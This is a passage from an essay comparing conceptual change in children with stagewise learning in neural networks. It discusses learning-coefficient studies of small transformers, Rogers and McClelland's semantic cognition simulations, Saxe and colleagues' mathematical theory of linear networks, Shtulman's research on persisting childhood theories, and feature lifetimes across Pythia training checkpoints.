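For ε = 0.0001, the first network's weight has to be within 0.01 of the best value, while the second's can be up to 0.1 away. A lower λ therefore means the weights need less precision, and researchers treat λ as a measure of how complex a solution is. Lau and colleagues describe it informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

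The theory's account of stages concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After *n* examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the loss. Take a rough, simple solution with a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, and a more accurate, complex one with a loss of 0.29 and λ = 40. After 10,000 examples the simple solution has the lower free energy (3,092 against 3,268). After 100,000 the complex one does (29,461 against 30,115). The learner switches at about 31,000 examples, and it switches abruptly because a small difference in free energy makes a large difference in probability.

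Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights and has no such spread of beliefs. It is still unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary training, so for real networks it only suggests where stages might be found.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ at many checkpoints by making small random changes to the weights, favouring those that kept the loss low, and measuring the average rise in loss. They then divided training into periods at the points where λ levelled off, and checked what the model had learned in each.

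| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use the position of a token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop, and the model begins to learn from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

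Other training runs divided in similar ways. The match between λ and the model's abilities is impressive because the researchers could find the boundaries without knowing what the model was learning. But the stages are less separate than the table suggests. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this measurably affected the model's output.

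The theory does not fit the experiments neatly. λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has probably not reached. λ also fell during the third stage, although the standard account describes moves towards greater complexity. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models go through the same stages, and they have not yet shown that changes in λ cause changes in a model's structure.

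### Attention heads that change roles

The same small model provides the closest thing to reorganization within a language model's circuits. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ for one attention head at a time, holding all other weights fixed. It also estimated λ on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. Both kinds of estimate are called refined local learning coefficients.

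The heads began with similar λ values, which gradually diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their λ curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. The two induction heads finished with almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher λ on code. Further tests confirmed that this head had specialized in patterns common in code.

Some heads also changed function. At first, heads in both layers separately memorized short, common token sequences. After about step 8,500, first-layer heads began to lose some of the simpler sequences and to pass information to second-layer heads. One first-layer head that had helped predict one set of sequences at step 8,500 was mainly helping to close brackets by the end of training. The new arrangement allowed the model to handle nested brackets.

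This is more than adding a part, since an existing part switched functions. But some sequences only moved from the first layer to the second. The model can do the same work in a different place, just as a feature can change direction, without changing which things it treats as the same kind.

Later work by the group comes closer to showing how the model itself classifies tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measured how changes to each head affect the prediction of individual tokens, and placed tokens close together if the heads responded to them in similar ways. At step 900, the types of token were largely mixed together. Over roughly the next 8,000 steps, word beginnings, word endings and other types moved apart, and repeated sequences separated as the induction circuit formed. The study also found a group of spaces and line breaks that nobody had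 been looking for. Four training runs gave similar pictures.

The model therefore came to distinguish tokens that it had at first handled alike, as in differentiation. However, these categories are based on form, so they provide little evidence about concepts such as "animal". Their timing can also change. *Patterning* (2026) describes how changing the mix of training data can make the induction circuit form earlier or later.

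### Do new circuits bring new concepts?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a change from rote memorization to principled understanding. Grokking is a strong case of reorganization when judged by one sign, the network's inferences. When the network has only memorized sums, it can infer nothing about new ones, but by the end of training it can solve them all. It also represents every pair of numbers with the same total by the same angles, including pairs it has never seen, so it has gained a concept by the definition used here.

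But the old contents translate easily into the new system, because the memorized answers were correct and the new method produces the same ones. Chemists who gave up phlogiston, by contrast, gave up beliefs that they could not state in terms of oxygen. The network changed how it finds answers without producing even local incommensurability.

Induction heads show only some of the signs. Many predictions change together, and "Mrs Potter" is a characteristic error. But that error comes from the new circuit, whereas a child who groups heavy aluminium with steel does so because of her old concept. There is also no evidence in the change that the model lost an earlier concept.

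This points to a general objection, which is that a model can gain a new circuit, and the skill that comes with it, without reorganizing its concept hierarchy. For example, it could acquire induction heads and still classify whales as fish.

The objection is right about most of this evidence. The studies measured errors, attention and λ, none of which shows which concepts contain which. A model could move "whale" from fish to mammal with little effect on λ, because few of its training tokens concern whales. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to stand out in the overall curve. To show reorganization, researchers would need to compare the overlaps between features before and after a stage.

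### Arithmetic by many small rules

It is also unclear whether large language models replace their methods as the modular-addition network did. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules in individual neurons.

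In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes those numbers more likely as the output. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. No single rule determines an answer such as 158, but many rules together favour it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. When they disabled the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

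They then examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. On average, neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution to accuracy at each checkpoint. Disabling the relevant rules ruined the model's arithmetic at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

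This is good evidence against a late change like grokking, but a change could still have happened early in training. Step 23,000 was the first of these checkpoints at which the model did arithmetic well. By then it had trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as induction heads need to form. The models also treat a number like 226 as one token, which makes it harder for them to learn the digit-by-digit methods that people use.

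A change can have a fast and a slow phase and still be enrichment. Kendiukhov describes research on models that learn new facts during further training. The circuit for a fact changes shape quickly at first, then keeps its shape while training makes it more efficient. Facts related to those the model has already learned are easier to add, as we would expect if new facts join an existing system.

### Stages in learning a hierarchy

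Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how a network's mechanisms form during training, can reply that a smooth overall curve may hide many small stages. A network might learn each arithmetic rule quickly even if it learns the full set slowly. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to look more gradual for similar reasons. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because gradual improvement no longer counts against it.

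In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for stages in a small linear network as it learned a concept hierarchy. They trained it to predict the properties of various animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. During training, they measured how giving more weight to one example, such as "dog", would affect the network's error on another, such as "sparrow".

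At first, learning about dogs helped the network learn about sparrows, because it was still learning what animals have in common. Later, learning about dogs made it worse at sparrows, because it was now learning what sets mammals apart from birds. The influence of one example on another peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without particular examples. Leaving an example out for a short period did the most damage when that period fell at the peak.

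Here the stages do involve concepts, and what the network concludes about sparrows from the same fact about dogs changes during training. But the network still separates animals from plants after it has learned to separate mammals from birds. The new concepts subdivide an old one, so this is enrichment by the definitions used here. Lee and colleagues found similar shifts in language models, but for brackets and repeated sequences rather than concepts like "bird". The linear network also learns each distinction along an S-shaped curve that ordinary gradual learning can produce, so the result equally supports the view that gradual learning explains everything that looks like rebuilding.

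## The view that gradual learning produces the reorganization

Training that changes a network's weights only slightly at each step can still produce what look like stages, as it did in the linear network that Lee and colleagues studied. The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland think that children's concepts change in much the same way. In *Semantic Cognition* (2003), they accept Carey's evidence that children's ideas about living things change deeply between about the ages of 4 and 10, and they agree with her that growing knowledge drives the change. But they doubt that the change requires children to replace one theory of living things with another.

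They point out that Carey says little about how accumulating new facts could lead to new concepts. Their own mechanism is a network that adjusts its connections a little after each experience. Over time, it learns to represent things as similar if they share properties that tend to occur together. On this view, children's concepts do reorganize, but without one theory replacing another.

### Why broad groups form first

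The network follows a design by David Rumelhart, one of the founders of connectionism. It receives an item such as "canary" and a relation such as "can", and learns to output the properties that complete the sentence: "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a robin than like a rose. The signal then passes through a small layer of units, whose activity is the network's representation of the item.

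Rogers and McClelland trained the network on two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. After 50 epochs, all eight representations were nearly the same. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150, the trees, flowers, birds and fish formed separate groups. Rogers and McClelland call this progressive differentiation, but it is mostly enrichment, as it was in Lee and colleagues' network.

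The order comes from how small weight changes add up. At first all the animals have almost the same representation, so a change that makes "move" more likely for the canary also makes it more likely for the salmon, which is correct. A change that makes "fly" more likely for the canary does the same for the salmon, which is wrong, so training on the salmon undoes it. The model learns shared properties first because changes for distinguishing properties cancel out until the representations have begun to separate.

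How quickly the network learns a property depends less on how often the property occurs than on whether it varies together with other properties. In this training set three items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow. Items with wings also tend to have feathers, fly and be called birds, but yellow items share no such set of properties. Rogers and McClelland call this pattern of many properties varying together "coherent covariation". In another simulation they made all properties equally common. The network learned properties that varied together in large groups fastest, then those matched only in pairs, then those unrelated to any others.

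People seem to be sensitive to the same thing. Rogers and McClelland cite an experiment by Billman and Knutson, in which adults studied drawings of invented animals. Two of the animals' properties always had the same strong correlation. The adults relied on it more in later judgements when those two properties were also correlated with two others.

### From colours to kinds

Carey's main evidence comes from the inferences children make. When children learn that people have a spleen, for example, younger children extend the fact to a wider range of things than older children do. Older children also treat different kinds of property differently. To look for similar changes, Rogers and McClelland used a larger training set of 21 plants and animals and taught the network a made-up fact about the maple: that it "can queem", "has queem" or "is queem".

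Between 500 and 2,500 epochs, the network learned which kinds of property go with which groups. At 500, it extended the new fact to all the plants, almost regardless of whether the relation was "can", "has" or "is". At 2,500, it still extended "can queem" to all the plants, but it extended "has a queem" only to the other trees. It extended "is queem" unevenly among the plants and to a few other things that looked like maples.

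This still only refines existing groups. To get a real reorganization, Rogers and McClelland relied on some properties being much easier to observe than others. A child sees an animal's colour at every encounter but learns about its insides only occasionally, perhaps at school. They gave sixteen of the plants and animals colours that cut across the natural groups, so that the rose, robin, salmon and maple were all red, and the daisy, canary, sunflower and sunfish all yellow.

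In one version, the network first learned only visible properties such as colour and size, and then all the properties. In another, the less visible properties gradually became more common in the training data. In both, the representations first grouped items by colour and later by natural kind, which is unsurprising because the data changed too.

A third version is more informative because the training stayed the same throughout. Visible properties were part of the correct answer to every question, while names, parts and behaviours were included only when the question asked for them. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) reports that after 500 epochs, the network had formed small clusters based mainly on colour, such as one containing the sunfish, daisy and canary. By 2,500 epochs, these had broken up, and the network grouped the items as plants and animals, with trees,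 flowers, birds and fish inside those groups. Rogers and McClelland write that the later groups "find no obvious progenitor in the earlier model's representations".

This is reorganization by the definitions used here, because old groups split and their members joined new ones. Colour shaped the early groups because it was always available, but the other properties varied together much more consistently and eventually mattered more.

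However, the match to children is loose. Rogers and McClelland did not try to reproduce Carey's numbers, and they say that no child really classes robins with roses. The training set contained only living things, so the network had nothing to contrast them with and could not show the change that Carey emphasizes most, the merging of animals and plants into "living thing". The network did show that a learner can reorganize its groups in small steps, from unchanging data.

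The same mechanism may explain why the people with Williams syndrome in Johnson and Carey's study reasoned about biology like six-year-olds despite knowing many facts about animals. They knew mostly names and visible body parts, while Rogers and McClelland's account gives more weight to the less obvious properties that animals and plants share. So these people may not be counterexamples to the view that accumulating facts leads to reorganization.

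### The mathematics of a two-layer network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, simplified the network until they could solve its learning exactly. Their version has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here *x* represents the input item, W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights, and *ŷ* is the list of predicted properties. A single-layer network could make exactly the same predictions after training, but it would learn them differently, as shown below.

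The theory starts from a table of which items have which properties. A singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern across the items (*v*) with a pattern across the properties (*u*). One mode might have positive values for animals and for "move", and negative values for plants and for "roots". The singular value *s* is the mode's strength, which is larger when the mode accounts for more of the table.

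If the starting weights are small, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. Let *a* be how much of a mode it has learned, from nearly 0 at the start to *s* at the end. The first layer carries the mode with strength *c* and the second with strength *d*, so *a* = *cd*. Each layer changes in proportion to the other layer's strength and to the error that remains:

τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*)

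τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*)

Small starting weights also keep *c* and *d* roughly equal, and the two equations then combine into one:

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The constant τ sets the unit of time. It equals 1 divided by the product of the number of items and the learning rate, so with four items and a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 250 epochs.

Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, then speeds up, and slows again as *a* approaches *s*. Starting from *a*₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

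*a*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

The same equation gives the time the network needs to get from *a*₀ to any later strength *a*:

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*a*(*s* − *a*₀) / *a*₀(*s* − *a*)]

Suppose the mode starts at a small value ε and counts as learned when it comes within ε of *s*. Substituting these values gives (τ/2*s*) ln[(*s* − ε)²/ε²], which for small ε is approximately

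*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

Because *s* is in the denominator, the network learns a mode that is twice as strong in a little more than half the time.

Broad distinctions usually have the strongest modes because they involve more items and more properties. Saxe and colleagues proved this for data generated by a process that imitates evolution, in which each property starts with a value at the root of a family tree and has a small chance of changing at every branch. Close relatives therefore share more properties than distant ones. In such data, modes become weaker with each level down the tree, and if every branch splits into the same number of smaller ones, learning time grows exponentially with depth.

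The order of learning depends on strength, though, not on breadth itself. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which mid-level groups, such as birds and fish, differ so much from one another that the network learns them before the broader group that contains them.

### A worked example

Take four items and seven properties, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
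|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues also use this table. Their scaling and starting strength are different, which changes the learning times but not their order. As given here, the table has four modes. The learning times below assume ε = 0.01, and the last column shows what each mode, once learned, adds to the prediction that a salmon can fly.

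| Mode | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength | Learning time | Effect on "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | +0.25 |
| Animal–plant | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | +0.25 |
| Canary–salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.6τ | −0.5 |
| Oak–rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 4.6τ | 0 |

The numbers in the last column follow from which items can fly. One item in four can fly, so a network that had learned only the all-items mode would predict flying with a strength of 0.25 for every item. Half the animals can fly, so adding the animal–plant mode would raise the prediction for a salmon to 0.5. Adding the canary–salmon mode would then lower it to 0.

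The modes overlap in time, so the prediction never gets as high as 0.5:

| Time | All items | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | "Salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 43% learned | 16% learned | 7% learned | 0.11 |
| 1.8τ | 98% | 75% | 27% | 0.30 |
| 3τ | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 4.6τ | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.00 |

The error peaks at about 0.3 near 1.8τ, well before the animal–plant mode's learning time of 3.0τ, because a mode is already half learned at about half its learning time. The network also makes a broader error before it has properly separated animals from plants, predicting that salmon have roots. This error peaks earlier, at about 0.22 near 1.3τ.

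No example in the data shows a salmon flying, and every example of a salmon pushes down the prediction that it can fly. That prediction rises anyway because training reduces the total error over all items and properties, and the quickest way to do that makes a few predictions temporarily worse.

A single-layer network never makes this mistake. Its modes follow τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, where *b* is the amount learned, so they all reach the same percentage of *s* at the same time. The contributions of +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5 therefore cancel at every moment, and the prediction that a salmon can fly stays at 0.

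Children sometimes make errors that they cannot have learned from observation, such as saying that worms have bones. Psychologists call these errors illusory correlations. Some researchers have taken them as evidence that children reason from theories, since a learner who only recorded which properties occur together should not make them. Rogers and McClelland found the same kind of error in their nonlinear network. The pine was the only plant in the training set without leaves. By epoch 1,500, training had corrected the network on this about 150 times, but it still strongly predicted that pines have leaves. The error disappeared as the pine's representation separated from those of the other plants.

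The example also reproduces how inferences narrow with age. Suppose the network learns a new fact about the salmon and extends it to other items according to how similar their representations are, where 1 is full strength. At 1τ, the fact extends to the canary with a strength of 0.82 and to the oak with 0.56. By the end of training, these strengths have fallen to 0.37 and 0.14. Carey also found that some inferences widen with age, since adults extend eating and breathing to plants and four-year-olds rarely do, but no inference in this example widens in that way.

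### Why smooth learning looks sudden

Learning in this network is continuous, and the same equation describes it throughout. The change looks sudden because the wait before it can be long. A mode of strength 1 always takes about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% learned. If the mode starts at 0.01, it takes about 1.2τ to reach 10%. If it starts at 0.000001, it takes 5.8τ. The smaller the starting value, the smaller the transition's share of the total learning time.

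Smaller starting values also make the errors larger, because one mode can be almost complete before the next has grown much. If the modes in the example started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the prediction that a salmon can fly would peak at about 0.43.

This weakens the common argument that a sudden change is evidence of rebuilding. A child who makes little progress for a year and then changes her answers within weeks may not have discarded a theory. A sharp rise in a language model's training curve is equally weak evidence, unless researchers can show that something other than the steady growth of one mode caused it. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition by showing that training removed the network's memorized answers.

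### Which categories a network can find

Another argument for theory-based accounts is that they solve a circular problem. A learner has to know which properties matter to decide which things are birds, but has to know which things are birds to find out which properties matter. A theory of what makes something a bird would tell her which properties matter. The linear network solves the problem without a theory, because each mode contains a pattern across items and a pattern across properties, and the network learns the two together.

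Saxe and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for a category hidden among many irrelevant items and properties. Suppose the category has *K*ₒ items and *K*_f properties, out of *N*ₒ and *N*_f in total. Its properties occur in its members with probability *p*, and everything else occurs with a lower probability *q*. The category's coherence is

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

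If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Above 1, it learns the category more accurately as *C* increases.

In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, where a category's properties occur in 40% of its members and 10% of other items, the first part of the formula equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can find it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, and the network misses it however long it trains. A category can therefore appear in a learner's concepts only when the data support it well enough, and new experience can raise its coherence above the threshold.

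### Whether anything becomes untranslatable

In the linear network, the data fix the modes before training starts, and training only increases their strengths. Anyone who knows the finished network can therefore describe an earlier one exactly. At 1.8τ, for instance, the network has nearly all of the all-items mode, three-quarters of the animal–plant mode and about a quarter of the canary–salmon mode. The later network can express more than the early one, but this is a gain in expressive power, not local incommensurability.

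The model from Saxe and colleagues partly supports the gradual view. All of its concepts are translatable, yet it goes through sudden changes, systematic errors and shifting inferences, so none of these is enough to establish that a child's concepts are incommensurable. But the model cannot show that children's concepts are all translatable, because its own are translatable as a result of how it was set up.

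The colour simulation is less clear-cut. Rogers and McClelland's suggestion that one might call its later system "incommensurate" with the earlier one seems too strong. The fully trained network can still identify which things are red, so it has the terms to describe most of what members of the old groups had in common, whereas modern chemistry has no such term for Priestley's groups.

The linear theory doesn't explain the colour simulation either. In the linear network, a mode that has grown never shrinks, and if all modes start equal, a stronger one stays ahead of a weaker one. Later distinctions can change which items are closest to each other, but the early distinctions remain. The theory therefore explains how broad groups divide into finer ones much better than it explains how one way of grouping replaces another.

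Two assumptions also make the network's task easier than a child's. Items arrive already separated, so the network never has to discover that canaries and salmon are different things. Saxe and colleagues show that each item could activate many input units without changing the result, but only if the patterns for different items are uncorrelated. Canaries and robins look alike from the start, so their patterns would be correlated. The solution also assumes a learner with almost no knowledge, whereas Carey's four-year-olds already know a great deal about animals. Saxe and colleagues say that learning can go very differently in a network that already has some knowledge.

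Linearity seems to be less of a problem. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a very small transformer on 92 sentences such as "robin has wings". Stronger modes again emerged earlier and more steeply. The probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose, then started to fall at about the point where the model began to distinguish pines from oaks. The trained model's similarities among the eight plants and animals correlated at 0.73, on average, with those in ten pretrained language models. But a match between finished models does not show that the large ones developed in the same way.

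### New concepts or new combinations?

Someone who shares Carey's view can grant all this and reply that the theory models differentiation but does not explain where new primitives (basic concepts that no combination of the old ones can express) come from. The network learns to draw finer distinctions among items using properties the researchers gave it, such as "move" and "roots", but it never acquires a property that was not on the list. A child who learns to separate weight from density has to acquire a new property, because at first she has no separate idea of density with which to record which things are dense.

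Connectionists can answer that the network does create a new concept, in the sense used here. Its internal units have no meaning before training, and none of the inputs or outputs the researchers chose represents the general contrast between animals and plants. The network learns that contrast because many properties vary with it, and then uses it to make predictions about new cases.

The answer is only partly successful. In the linear network, an item's position on the animal–plant contrast is a weighted sum of its listed properties, so the new concept can be defined in the old terms. A nonlinear network isn't necessarily limited in this way, but none of these simulations starts with something like a child's fused idea of weight and density and ends with two separate concepts. Trying to simulate that change would be a much more direct test than another simulation with birds and fish.

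Rogers and McClelland did not expect to convince Carey fully, mainly because their network does not learn about causes or explain anything. They mention Frank Keil's experiments, in which children heard about a raccoon that had come to look like a skunk. Older children said it was still a raccoon if it was wearing a costume, but many accepted that it had become a skunk if scientists had given it an injection as a baby. The animal looked the same in both stories, so the children must have been relying on what caused its appearance.

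Rogers and McClelland attribute the network's failings to its limited training data rather than to how it learns. They suggest that a network could learn about causes by predicting which events follow which, just as it learns which properties occur together, and that it could take in and produce explanations as it does other kinds of information. They sketch this proposal informally and do not test it in simulations, so their case is considerably weaker for causal understanding than for the order in which children learn to tell things apart.

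## The view that early concepts persist under later ones

The psychologist Andrew Shtulman thinks that people seldom leave their old concepts behind. He argues that an adult who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun still has the childhood idea that the Sun goes round the Earth, and has to suppress it to answer correctly. In contrast, Rogers and McClelland's network lost its early colour-based groups once it had learned which plants and animals belong together, and Carey describes children as leaving some of their old concepts behind.

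Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, call this view explanatory coexistence. They agree with Carey that a scientific theory can divide up a subject in ways that do not fit the earlier intuitive theory. But they reject the assumption, which they find in all the main accounts of conceptual change, that learners lose their old concepts once they have the new ones. The corresponding view for neural networks is that features formed early in training persist while later ones build up around them.

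### Old theories in adult minds

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including evolution, heat, matter and fractions. For half of them, science and the typical childhood theory give the same answer, and for the other half they give opposite answers. Four statements about life show the design:

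| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| True in the childhood theory | "Fish are alive" | "The sun is alive" |
| False in the childhood theory | "Coral is alive" | "Rocks are alive" |

If the students had replaced their childhood theory, they should have been equally quick with all four, but if they still had it, they should have hesitated over the coral and the sun, where the two theories differ.

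The students took an average of 3.77 seconds when the theories disagreed and 3.32 seconds when they agreed. They also made more mistakes when the theories disagreed, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points (inheritance) to 29 (matter). When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the delay remained and was statistically significant in nine of the ten subjects. The delay was 0.51 seconds in subjects that people usually master as teenagers or later, such as mechanics, and 0.38 seconds in those they master as children. This difference could mean that old theories slowly fade.

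Later results make it less likely that the old theories fade. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the same kind of test to 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds for students and 0.69 seconds for older adults. But the older adults were slower at everything, and as a share of average response time the delays were similar, at about 10% for students and 12% for older adults. Fractions also account for part of the difference between the groups. Most people need longer to work out that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 than to see that 12/13 is greater than 1/13, whatever they believed as children. Without fractions, the average delays are 0.31 and 0.54 seconds. The old theories show no sign of fading, but there is little evidence that their influence grows.

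The older group included ten science professors, who made fewer mistakes than the others but still had a delay of 0.46 seconds. Humanities professors had a delay of 0.82 seconds and people in other jobs 0.72. With so few professors, Shtulman and Harrington could not tell whether expertise shortens the delay. The professors also judged statements on topics ranging from light to illness, and most of the statements were outside their own fields.

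In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to reduce the conflict between the two. They had 138 students judge statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of these subjects. The tutorial explained the science and corrected common mistakes, such as thinking that only things that move by themselves are alive. In the subject they studied, students had been 10 percentage points less accurate when science and intuition disagreed than when they agreed, and the tutorial reduced this gap to 4 points. Students also answered more slowly when science and intuition disagreed, and this delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds. But it fell just as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so practice with the task probably explains the change. Shtulman and Young conclude that the students still thought of both answers but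 had become better at choosing the right one.

### Other explanations of the delay

A person with a single, up-to-date concept might show a delay too. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, but nobody infers from this that they have an old theory in which penguins are not birds. Coral is a similarly unusual living thing. Shtulman and Lombrozo accept that slow and mistaken answers are only indirect evidence, and that they could also come from conflicts within one theory or among smaller pieces of knowledge like those diSessa describes.

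The best evidence for this view comes from people with Alzheimer's disease. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what it means for something to be alive. The patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing, while healthy people of the same age did the opposite. Many patients also said that the sun is alive and that plants are not, as young children do. It is hard to attribute these answers to the sun and plants being unusual examples, because the patients also gave a childlike definition of life. They had no such trouble with physics questions that made similar demands on memory and attention. Even so, the disease may have removed the patients' later knowledge and left simple associations between life and movement rather than a complete childhood theory.

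Shtulman and Lombrozo consider several reasons why old theories might survive. People may have only partly replaced them. But expert biologists also hesitate over whether plants are alive, and it seems unlikely that they have only half learned biology. The old theories might also be useless leftovers, or part of a fast, intuitive kind of reasoning that teaching does not affect.

Shtulman and Lombrozo prefer the explanation that old theories persist because they remain useful. Someone can explain a giraffe's long neck intuitively just by thinking about how it helps the giraffe, but a proper evolutionary explanation depends on facts about the giraffe's ancestors that few people know.

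This last explanation also makes sense for neural networks. Training tends to preserve a feature as long as it reduces the prediction error. In modular addition, the memorized answers stopped being useful once the network could calculate, and weight decay removed them. By contrast, text about sunrises and warm coats appears throughout a language model's training, so the everyday concepts may well remain useful alongside the scientific ones.

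The closest parallel to Shtulman's results would be a model that has learned to class whales as mammals but still groups them with fish somewhere in its activations. Studies that track features through training have mostly tested whether individual features last, which is a simpler question. A feature that lasts may have been useful from the start, so it isn't necessarily outdated.

### How long features last

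Ge and colleagues found that most features last a long time once they form. They counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its direction there had a length above 0.3. In Pythia-160M, most of the features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints.

A lifetime above 60% is close to the longest possible for most of these features. Pythia's public checkpoints are closely spaced at the start, and 11 of the 32 come before step 1,000, when most of these features began to form. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is therefore present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

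The crosscoder also identified features that were present before training. They weakened suddenly at about step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. So not all early features last, and those that do mostly formed during training.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern for all checkpoints. These lifetimes therefore show that the shared pattern is useful throughout training, but they don't show how closely the feature's real pattern at step 1,000 matched its final one.

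### A small group of early features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, directly compared firing patterns between checkpoints. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They then recorded how strongly every feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens.

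The study matched features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their firing patterns, and accepted a match if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature counted as persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard, so matched features may not always be the same feature.

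By this rule, 51 features persisted in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 73% of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were already present. The smaller model still predicted text poorly at that point, with an error above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. Roughly a third of the persistent features had fired weakly even at step 0, so training partly strengthened patterns already in the random starting weights.

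These early dates are less striking than they seem, because the rule favours features that form early. To be stable at four of the six checkpoints, a feature has to exist by step 40,000, which excludes anything that forms during the last 72% of training. Stecher and colleagues point out that when they required stability at all six checkpoints, every qualifying feature was present by step 1,000, but that has to be true because step 1,000 is one of the six.

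The persistent features are also a small minority. In Pythia-160M, they made up 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end of training, or about 2%. Ge and colleagues found that most features last, but the two results are hard to compare because the tools differ so much. A crosscoder is designed to find features that checkpoints share, while separately trained sparse autoencoders can miss a feature that is still there.

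Broad features, which fire in many different contexts, were much more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%. However, these percentages do not fit the other totals. Pythia-160M had about 3,200 active features at step 1,000, so 43% of the broadest quarter would be about 340 features, but only 37 of the features active then qualified as persistent. The difference between broad and narrow features is more believable than the exact rates, though part of it may arise because a sparse autoencoder has more examples for relearning a broad feature at each checkpoint.

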